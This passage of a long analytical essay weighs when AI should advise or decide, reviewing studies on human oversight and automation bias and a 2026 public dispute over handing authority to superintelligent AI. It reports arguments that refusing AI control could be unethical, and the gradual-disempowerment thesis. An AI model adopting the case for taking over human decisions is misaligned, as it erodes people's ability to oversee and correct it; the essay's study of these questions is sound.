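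The conclusion as stated is false, though. People choose the training data, design the system and decide to use it on parole cases or insurance claims, and anybody harmed can blame them, whatever the law says about who pays. Huq makes the related argument that people are always involved at some stage, so the dispute is about when.

Tasioulas accepts this, calling it "a vitally important point", and makes a narrower claim instead. The people who build and adopt a system answer for it in a general way to everyone it affects, whereas a judge answers to you for your case. That direct, personal kind of responsibility is lost when a system replaces the judge.

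I think... 

A judge can explain her own reasoning to the person whose case she decided. When software makes the decision, the head of the department that bought it has no reasoning of his own to explain, because he never considered the case.

How much this loss matters depends on who would otherwise have decided. The loss is real for a judge or a surgeon, but a bank officer who applies a credit policy he didn't write was never very answerable to the customer. A regulator may also find it easier to make a company explain and repair one faulty system than the separate habits of fifty officers.

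Tasioulas supports the second premise by describing AI as a system that pursues whatever goal its makers gave it and cannot evaluate whether the goal is worth pursuing. That describes a chess program well, but a current language model can produce long arguments about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The premise now depends on the claim, which is harder to defend, that producing such arguments isn't commitment. For practical purposes it probably isn't, since a chatbot has no job or reputation to lose when people blame it.

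Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't justify keeping AI out of decisions entirely. A judge who reads an AI recommendation before ruling is still responsible for the ruling, unless she simply signs whatever the AI recommends.

### Choices worth making yourself

Some decisions seem to lose their point when somebody else makes them. Tasioulas's example is choosing a life partner. You have reason to choose well, but also reason to make the choice your own, even if a benevolent parent or a government data analyst has better judgement than you. The argument runs:

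1. Some choices are valuable partly because of who makes them.
2. Handing such a choice to AI destroys that part of its value, even if the AI chooses better.
3. So people should keep these choices for themselves.

The same thought may explain why the parents refuse an AI as their child's main friend, and it can apply to professionals too. Tasioulas reports that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein favour algorithms in many settings but concede that people in authority may feel like cogs in a machine when they lose their discretion. He also worries that judges who stop deciding real cases may lose the ability to tell when the AI is wrong.

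In war, the argument for human decisions concerns the person who dies, not the satisfaction of the person who chooses. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a joint statement by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, that calls the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral red line. They reach the Pope's conclusion without relying on theology. The idea is that whoever takes a life should at least have faced the decision to take it.

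Huq distrusts such arguments because "dignity" means too many things. He cites a survey that found five senses of the word in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reviews the motives for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He prefers legal mechanisms that strengthen human agency to relying only on a human in the loop.

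Handing over a choice is also a choice, and a woman who asks her mother to find her a husband has not obviously given up her autonomy. The argument gives each person a reason to keep certain decisions, but no reason to stop others from handing theirs over. Killing is different because the victim never agreed to the arrangement. People applying for parole or a job have not agreed either, but the decision is not theirs to make, so the argument has to rely on the first two arguments.

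One small experiment, *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust* (Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues, 2025), tested how it feels to hand over a choice to generative AI. Its 103 French-speaking participants, recruited mostly through Quebec universities and social networks, read 20 short scenarios about using an AI conversational tool. In one, the participant is opening a pastry shop and needs a logo. Some participants read that the AI offered several logos, and that they picked one and checked it with a friend who is a graphic designer. The others read that the AI made a single logo, which they used at once.

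Participants who kept more of the decision for themselves reported a stronger sense of agency, or control, averaging about 5.3 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The two groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of how respectfully the AI treated them or how far it respected their human nature. That null result is weak evidence, because the reported statistics imply that only 50 to 56 people entered the main analyses, too few to reliably reveal anything but a large difference. The scenarios also involved people using AI for themselves, not appearing before a judge or an employer, so the study addresses the value of making a choice but hardly touches on the value of being heard.

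The subject of the decision mattered more than the amount of human involvement. Participants rated the appropriateness of AI decisions about health at roughly 3 out of 7, compared with 4.0 to 4.8 for business, the humanities, the arts and technology. The health ratings stayed low even when the person kept more control.

### Whether the objection is really about accuracy

If people object to AI mainly because they expect it to be wrong, the three arguments explain little of public opinion. A study from the first months of ChatGPT gives some evidence that they do. In *Judgements of research co-created by Generative AI*, Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 Americans about a senior scientist who delegates part of a research project. For about half of them, the helper was a PhD student with two years' experience, and for the rest it was a large language model such as ChatGPT. Participants rated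 five kinds of work, from coming up with ideas to analysing the statistics.

Participants rated delegation to the language model as less morally acceptable than delegation to a student, by 0.78 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the language-model group gave a lower rating than about 78% of the people in the student group. The language-model group also trusted the scientist less, by 0.80 standard deviations, and expected the work to be less accurate, by 0.85.

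People's moral ratings were strongly correlated with their accuracy ratings (0.81). Niszczota and Conway suggest that people may call the delegation immoral because they expect bad science from it, in which case the objection should ease as models improve. The correlation doesn't establish this, because people who dislike the whole idea may rate it low on every question, and participants never learned how accurate the model was. Only 38% of participants had used ChatGPT, and language models have become far better at research since then, so the size of the effect may be different today.

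Later work only partly supports the earlier findings. The Quebec study found resistance concentrated in health, but it compared more AI with less AI, not AI with a person, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2023 gap. The American polls of 2026 still show wide opposition to AI making decisions about people, even though the models had improved greatly over three years. This is some evidence that accuracy isn't the whole explanation, although many respondents may not have noticed the improvement.

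*A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review on Huq's article, raises the possibility that the public will in time stop preferring human decisions and call for decisions by AI. That seems plausible for people who object to AI because it makes mistakes. But the offenders in Dhami's study wanted a human judge even though they accepted that the human might make more errors.

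## The case for AI advice with a human final decision

Swiss respondents choosing among the four levels of control most often preferred AI advice with a human final decision, both before and after ChatGPT came out. Americans asked about loans or parole, however, more often want no AI at all. In lending, for example, combining AI advice with a human decision is appealing because the bank benefits from the system's accuracy and the loan officer can catch its mistakes. The applicant can also call the officer to argue her case, and she knows whom to blame if he refuses her unfairly.

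An officer who overrules the system can turn a right decision into a wrong one, although it may seem that the worst he could do is add nothing. Whether he protects applicants depends on how often he does that and how often he catches a real mistake, and researchers have measured both.

### What would change people's minds

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether certain kinds of AI should be developed, why, and what would change their answer. About half judged AI in five jobs: lawyer, elementary school teacher, IT support specialist, telemarketer, and interviewer deciding who qualifies for government programmes. The rest judged five personal health tools, ranging from medical advice to healthier recipes. The average scores imply that about 84% of answers favoured developing the personal tools and 59% the professional ones. Only about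 38% favoured the AI teacher.

People weighed costs against benefits in more than nine in ten explanations about IT support. In three in ten explanations about the teacher, they appealed to a rule, such as that children need a human touch. When people said what would make them switch sides, 53% of answers mentioned how well the system works, including its errors, biases and handling of private data. Effects on society, such as lost jobs, came up in 42%, and how people use the system, including whether anyone supervises it, came up in 32%.

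One participant would accept the AI interviewer if it read and screened applications but did not decide on them. This is the middle position, but it leaves open what happens to the applications the AI screens out. If nobody looks at them, the AI alone has rejected them, as with the recruitment filter described earlier.

Performance was the most common condition, so many people may want a human involved mainly to guard against mistakes. But Mun and colleagues didn't ask who should make the final decision, so their survey can't show how many people would accept decisions made without a human if the system worked well enough.

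### An experiment with a person in the loop

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether the human does guard against mistakes. Their 292 participants were mostly students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The algorithm was a statistical model, not generative AI, and the experiment took place in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It worked as follows:

1. Participants read short profiles of 20 real American high school students, each with nine facts such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. They had to predict each student's percentile rank in a national maths test.
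2. Before every fifth profile, they chose whether their next recommendations would come from the statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them, truthfully, that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For any one student, the two recommendations differed by at most two percentiles.
3. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could submit it or change it.
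4. A randomly chosen prediction earned each participant up to 15 Swiss francs, depending on how close it was. Nobody learned during the experiment how accurate the predictions were.

Participants who could not change the recommendation chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to change it raised that share by 7 percentage points. Participants were choosing between two advisers, so these results don't show that people would rather have an algorithm decide than decide for themselves.

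Predictions were slightly less accurate, however, when people could change the recommendation. They missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when the recommendation stood. The difference is about 3% and barely statistically significant. It still counts against seeing the human as a safeguard, because people changed 63% of the recommendations and made them worse overall. People who could make changes were also more confident in the results than those who could not (48 out of 100 compared with 41).

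Worse, participants were less likely to correct the biggest mistakes. When the recommendation was off by at least 26 percentiles, 60% of participants changed it, compared with 64% when the error was smaller. They also made smaller changes to the badly wrong recommendations than to the others.

This is probably less because the participants were lazy than because they had the same nine facts as the model. If a student is brilliant at maths but has an average-looking profile, the model's prediction will be far out, and the person checking it won't be able to tell from the profile. A loan officer who can ring the applicant is in a better position to spot errors. Sele and Chugunova note that expertise and information could change the result.

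Participants still wanted people to monitor algorithms in important decisions. Asked how often this should happen, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30% chose 100.

### Checking a language model

Checking generative AI is also difficult because a wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles designed so that a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

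In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles and always chose the final answer themselves.

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by nearly 12 points out of 100, although about half its answers were wrong.

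Two later experiments had similar results in their conditions without time pressure or rewards. Across all three experiments, people caught between 20% and 25% of the wrong answers and overruled between 7% and 20% of the right ones.

These rates may understate how well people check AI answers. The planted errors were ones that people tend to make themselves, which probably made them harder to catch. The rates also cover only people who chose to open the chat, who tended to trust AI more. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters less because the researchers controlled when it was wrong.

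*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

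Doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice was flawed in three of six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it got about 62% of the flawed ones right. That is far below 90.5%, but it means the doctors reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases where blindly following ChatGPT would presumably have led to a wrong one. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether the doctors would have done better without it.

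Experience helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. (The suggestions were simulated, and this was not generative AI.)

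Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

Getting people to check AI answers more carefully doesn't necessarily help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then had them judge its answers. In one study, participants could check its claims online, and they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. In another, reading GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers helped people when its own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

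People are similarly overconfident when they oversee AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt sure of the result but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of specific tests that could have exposed them.

Human review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology. This checking was easier because a clinician who was in the room can remember what the patient said. Omissions may still be hard to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

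A reviewer's knowledge seems to matter more than her effort. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model did better than people or the model did alone. They suggest that some of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. They also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The case for routine checking therefore gets harder to make as models overtake people at more tasks.

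### When a reviewer improves the result

The rates at which a reviewer catches errors and overrules right answers are enough to work out whether the reviewer helps. Suppose an insurer's AI system recommends paying or refusing each of 1,000 claims and is right about 900 of them. The claims handler who makes the final decision catches 20% of the wrong recommendations and overrules 7% of the right ones, roughly the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Since a claim is either paid or refused, overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right result.

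The handler corrects 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations but wrongly overrides 63 of the 900 right ones. The insurer gets 857 right decisions, 43 fewer than if it had followed the system every time.

If the system is right about only 600 claims, the same handler corrects 80 of the 400 wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 42 of the 600 right ones, leaving 638 right decisions. He is no better at his job than before, but there are more wrong recommendations for him to correct and fewer right ones for him to change by mistake.

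In general, if the system is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and overrules a share *f* of its right ones, the final accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review improves on the system's accuracy only if *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *f*). For this handler, the threshold is 0.20/0.27, or about 74%.

Some reviewers are much better at catching errors. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed 46 people X-rays with simulated advice, not from generative AI, on whether a bone was broken. The advice was right about 65% of the time. Participants accepted 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice, so about 79% of their final answers were right. The researchers had chosen fractures that were easy to see.

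The table applies rounded rates from these experiments to the insurer's 1,000 claims. The last row is hypothetical and shows what a reviewer who seldom interferes without good reason would achieve.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice caught | Right advice overruled | Right decisions if AI gets 600 right | Right decisions if AI gets 900 right | Reviewer helps if AI accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
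| Chatbot users (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 7% | 638 | 857 | 74% |
| Chatbot users with rewards and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 42% | 8% | 720 | 870 | 84% |
| People checking X-ray advice (van Maanen and colleagues) | 74% | 18% | 788 | 812 | 80% |
| Invented careful reviewer | 42% | 2% | 756 | 924 | 95% |

The people who checked X-rays catch by far the most errors, but when the system is accurate they do the most damage because they overrule the most correct advice. If the system were right 99% of the time, a reviewer who overruled only 1% of its correct recommendations would have to catch 99% of its mistakes to avoid lowering overall accuracy.

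Real reviewers wouldn't keep the same rates at every level of accuracy. Someone who rarely sees the system fail may wrongly overrule it less often, but may also stop checking its decisions. The table also counts every mistake as equally bad. If the handler's 20 corrections gave patients urgent treatment that the system would have refused, and his 63 errors were small payments the insurer didn't owe, most people would probably want him to keep reviewing claims.

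### Better review, and appeals

Defenders of the middle position can reply that these experiments mostly tested poor human review. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They caught 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the ordinary condition, and overruled fewer of its right ones. This means they got better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. A bank can't give its loan officers the same feedback, because it learns months or years later whether a borrower repays and never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

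Warnings about particular cases are more practical. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and score showing how far to trust it. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so part of the protection that the human reviewers seemed to provide came from more AI.

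Employers can also ask people to check less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people start rubber-stamping decisions when they have too many to approve. It recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person approving each decision above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and only monitoring the rest. That would also save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can give doctors more editing to do.

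It is hard to predict how much checking a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Human review can be more useful for appeals than for routine checking, because the person who complains often knows something that the system didn't. Suppose the insurer follows its system on all 1,000 claims and gets 900 right, then 100 customers appeal, half of them with good reason. A handler who catches 42% of wrong decisions and overrules 8% of right ones would correct 21 decisions and wrongly overturn 4, leaving 917 right. If the same handler reviewed every claim, only 870 would be right.

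This supports human involvement, but not especially AI advice with a human final decision, because in the example AI makes every decision and a person hears only the complaints. Appeals also help only people who realise that a decision was wrong and have the time and confidence to contest it.

The remaining argument for a human final decision is that a person can answer for it, even if she makes it no more accurate. A loss of 0.6 percentiles in accuracy, as in the Zurich experiment, seems acceptable in return for having somebody to argue with and blame. Sele and Chugunova suggest that their participants may have accepted the loss, or may not have known about it. An extra 43 wrong decisions in every 1,000 is much harder to defend to the customers who get them.

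The evidence on accuracy also weakens the argument from responsibility. Someone who accepts four out of five of the AI's wrong answers is often signing a decision she hasn't really made. If the customer asks why she refused the claim, she can only repeat the AI's explanation. To answer for the decision in Tasioulas's sense, she needs the time and information to reach her own view, which would also make her better at catching mistakes.

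When information is confidential, leaving the final decision to a human has a further drawback, because both the AI system and a member of staff read the file. The reviewer might stop the system from revealing too much, but the experiments above tested puzzles, forecasts and diagnoses, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen. Reviewers will probably do best when the information is their own. If your AI assistant shows you an email to your manager before sending it, you know at once whether you want it to mention your hospital visit. But by the twentieth email of the day, you may be approving them without reading them.

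## The case for letting AI decide

Someone who approves her AI assistant's emails without reading them has already let it decide what her colleagues learn about her, so she might as well let it send them without her approval. People who want AI to decide make a similar argument about diagnoses, loans and even court cases, where they say human sign-off can make decisions slower and less accurate without adding any judgement. Few members of the public agree, and even most daily users of AI don't want it deciding on loans.

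Supporters of letting AI decide argue that where it decides more accurately, cheaply or fairly than people do, keeping a person in charge leaves patients, applicants and defendants worse off. They also argue that adults should be free to leave their own choices to anyone they like, including a machine.

### What it costs to insist on a person

The best recent support for the claim about results comes from medicine. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials.

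The test used simulations of 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. In each one, the physician or AI system making the diagnosis asks questions, orders tests, sees the results and gives a final answer when ready. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, propose diagnoses, debate them, and weigh what each test might reveal against its price. Microsoft estimates that the tests MAI-DxO ordered cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians ordered.

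In 100 cases like these, the physicians would miss 64 diagnoses and the system would miss 17. On more typical emergency department cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

Some conditions of the test favoured the system. The physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or to a team. Without reference materials the physicians had scored only 22%. Access to those materials raised their score by 14 points, and asking a colleague might have raised it more. An earlier account, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), put the system's success rate at more than four times the physicians', but the ratio is 2.3 when the physicians have reference materials. The simulation also did not require anyone to get the facts from a frightened or forgetful patient. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex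 Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the study did not establish whether patients would fare better, which Microsoft hopes to learn from a hospital study in Boston.

These conditions might shrink the 47-point gap, but they seem unlikely to close it. Many patients can't see a specialist quickly, so their realistic alternative is a generalist.

Having a doctor check the system's answers might not help much. Even the people who were best at checking a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments would no longer improve a system's yes-or-no decisions once it was right about 84% of the time. Diagnoses are harder to correct, because a doctor who spots a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

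In criminal courts, supporters of AI put more weight on fairness and speed. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) describes how people rely on the cases they remember most easily, move towards the sentence the prosecutor asked for, and judge the same case differently on different occasions. Anger and sadness also affect them. AI could reduce these errors and shorten trials by organising the evidence. But a model can learn discrimination from old judgments, so somebody has to test whether it is fairer than the judges it would replace.

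### When people don't favour the human

Watamura and colleagues tested whether people discount an AI's opinion when a human judge disagrees with it, as would be expected if they objected to AI itself. They ran two experiments, each with about 1,700 Japanese adults. Participants imagined deciding a sentence in a criminal trial, as Japanese citizens do alongside professional judges.

Participants in the first experiment read about a woman who had strangled her sleeping husband. Some were told that he had regularly abused her, and the others that she was fed up with his chronic illness. An experienced judge and an AI trained on a great deal of case law had the same information but always disagreed, with one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

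Watamura and colleagues found that participants' scores were no higher when the judge wanted prison than when the AI did, which suggests that they did not side with the judge. The abuse did affect the scores, lowering the average from 5.2 to 3.4. A second experiment, about a man who killed his terminally ill mother, gave the same result.

Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may treat an AI's opinion as equal to a judge's. But participants could have produced the same scores by ignoring both recommendations and relying on the story. Every participant saw two conflicting recommendations, so the experiments can't show which explanation is right.

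The first experiment also excluded 948 of its 1,735 participants for getting details of the story wrong. The remaining 787 were unusually careful readers, who may have felt less need for anyone's advice. With that many participants, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of just under half a point, so a strong preference for the judge is unlikely, at least in this group.

Watamura and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In one, 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions in important legal matters as more useful than those of human experts. In another, people imagining their own divorce trusted a human judge more than an algorithm and were more willing to bring their case to the judge.

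People might also be expected to insist on a human for ethical advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used letters that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his New York Times column on moral dilemmas. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters, with one of his replies as a style guide.

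Their pilot study had 187 participants, including business students and a panel of academics and clergy. Participants found the two sources about equally useful. When they saw both answers without knowing the source of each, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

In the main study, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 658 people to three groups and analysed the answers of 642. Each person saw five dilemmas.

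| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to receive advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both answers, truthfully labelled | The more useful answer | 53.2% |
| Both answers, unlabelled | The more useful answer | 46.3% |

Disclosing the source shifted about seven choices in a hundred towards the human. The drop between the top two rows is larger, at 19 points. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to people seeing how good the AI's advice was, but some of it probably comes from the change of question. A person can want a human to hear about her family quarrel and still find the AI's answer more useful.

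In both studies, a person had the final say. The results therefore support AI advice at least as much as AI decisions, but they do show that people don't automatically discount whatever comes from a machine.

### Handing over your own choices

People are free to let a fund manager, even a bad one, invest their savings. The argument from freedom is that they should also be free to let AI decide for them, provided that any loss falls mainly on them and they can resume deciding for themselves. This covers a patient who lets AI choose her treatment, but not an employer who lets it choose between applicants.

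Confidential information makes it harder to say which choices are only yours. If you choose an assistant to answer your messages, it also reads what your sister told you about her divorce, although she had no part in that choice.

The freedom to delegate also benefits people less when they misjudge the AI they are delegating to. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) gave 300 people economic choices about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing it and playing strategic games. Participants first chose for themselves. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

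In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals tended to expect the AI to choose as they had. People with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment but asked participants to predict other people's choices, participants projected their own tastes just as much, but their predictions were far more accurate.

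He and colleagues use a simple model to show how such mistakes lead people to delegate too much. Suppose you are deciding how much of your savings to keep in shares. The best figure this year is 60% for an average person and 80% for you, because you like risk. The AI would choose 50% for everybody, so it would miss your ideal by 30 points.

In the model, people expect the AI to choose the average person's ideal, plus a fraction *r* of the AI's real bias, plus a fraction *p* of their own difference from the average. If the average ideal is 60%, yours is 80%, the AI's real bias is −10 points, and both fractions are a half, you expect it to pick 60 − 5 + 10 = 65%, which is only 15 points from your ideal.

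The harm from an error grows with the square of the error's size, so you expect to lose 225 but actually lose 900. If working out the right figure yourself would take effort equivalent to a loss of 300, you would delegate because you expect to lose only 225, and you would end up losing three times as much as if you had done the work.

Improving the AI can even leave you worse off. If it gave everybody 30%, you would expect it to choose 60 − 15 + 10 = 55%, for a loss of 625, so you would do the work yourself and lose only 300. If it gave everybody 50%, it would look good enough to use, but you would lose more than 300 by using it.

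Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that you could tell the AI you like risk, whereas GPT-4o in the experiment was choosing for a human user in general. But this helps only with the preferences you think to mention. He and colleagues also accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's habit of projecting their own tastes onto the AI will be harder to change, because people with different preferences will still be guessing at the same answer.

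### Accuracy and values

Microsoft's 83% figure is meaningful because every case had a known diagnosis to check against. The choice of treatment that follows often has no right answer. Two patients with the same illness may want different treatments, one to live as long as possible and the other to keep working.

Decisions about other people also require more than accurate prediction. A bank's system might predict very accurately who will repay a loan, but somebody still has to decide whether to refuse everyone with a one-in-ten risk of default or accept more risk to lend to first-time borrowers.

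Supporters can answer that people should choose the rule and AI should apply it, probably more consistently than fifty loan officers would. This is the easiest version of their view to defend, since people still choose the values. But the argument suits a scoring system with a published cut-off better than a generative model. Nobody writes down how much weight a generative model gives to a missed payment or a sick child, and the people relying on it may assume that it weighs such things as they would.

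### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how far to take the argument from performance. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

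Proponents argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. By the same reasoning, they say, if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

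Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a New York Times conference the same month, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

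Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. Castro quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where a ruler's efficiency never justified giving up self-determination.

He also distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his view that giving AI more agency in many such tasks "will save a lot of lives". He would still slow or stop some of these uses, for example if they threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough human supervision.

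Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

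Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. But he thinks that no AI company has a better plan than handing over control, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said in a lecture at Harvard that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, and that not all of them think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

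The three executives seem to agree more about everyday decisions than their quarrel suggests. Wang's and Altman's remarks are about society as a whole, and neither objects to AI driving a car or diagnosing an illness. All three of their companies sell AI that carries out tasks. The public disagrees with the executives much more than they disagree with one another, since around half of Americans want no AI involved in a loan decision.

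Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for a single task but is harder to apply as tasks add up. If AI decided every mortgage application in a country, each decision would be a task, but together they would settle who can buy a home. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even small improvements in AI can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. It says that as AI replaces human work and thought, controls such as voting and consumer choice lose some of their force, without any sudden takeover.

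A supporter of AI decisions could reply that legislators can rewrite the lending rules or take the decisions back, but this is true only while enough people still know how to judge a mortgage application and voters can tell what has gone wrong. Governments could also limit how many decisions go to AI, but then some applicants would get the less accurate decisions that AI was meant to prevent.

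## Whether people refuse AI more as information becomes more confidential

If AI decided every mortgage application in a country, it would also read every applicant's payslips, debts and spending. The opinion polls can't show whether people object to AI more strongly as the information it handles becomes more private.

Experiments with AI agents address this question more directly, but most of them are about what information an assistant may share, not whether it should decide on a loan or a claim. They suggest that people object mainly to certain kinds of sharing. There is also good evidence that some people tell a chatbot things they would hide from another person.

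### What people let an assistant share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 Americans online and dropped two for invalid answers. The participants imagined training a personal assistant that books flights, files taxes, plans meals and so on. Each of them answered 20 questions about what the assistant could share with the tools it uses, such as a travel booking service. For each piece of data they had four options:

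1. Always share it.
2. Share it this time, but ask again next time.
3. Don't share it this time, but ask again next time.
4. Never share it.

In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. To make participants cautious, the researchers asked beforehand about their privacy worries and warned them that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data.

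| Kind of task | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
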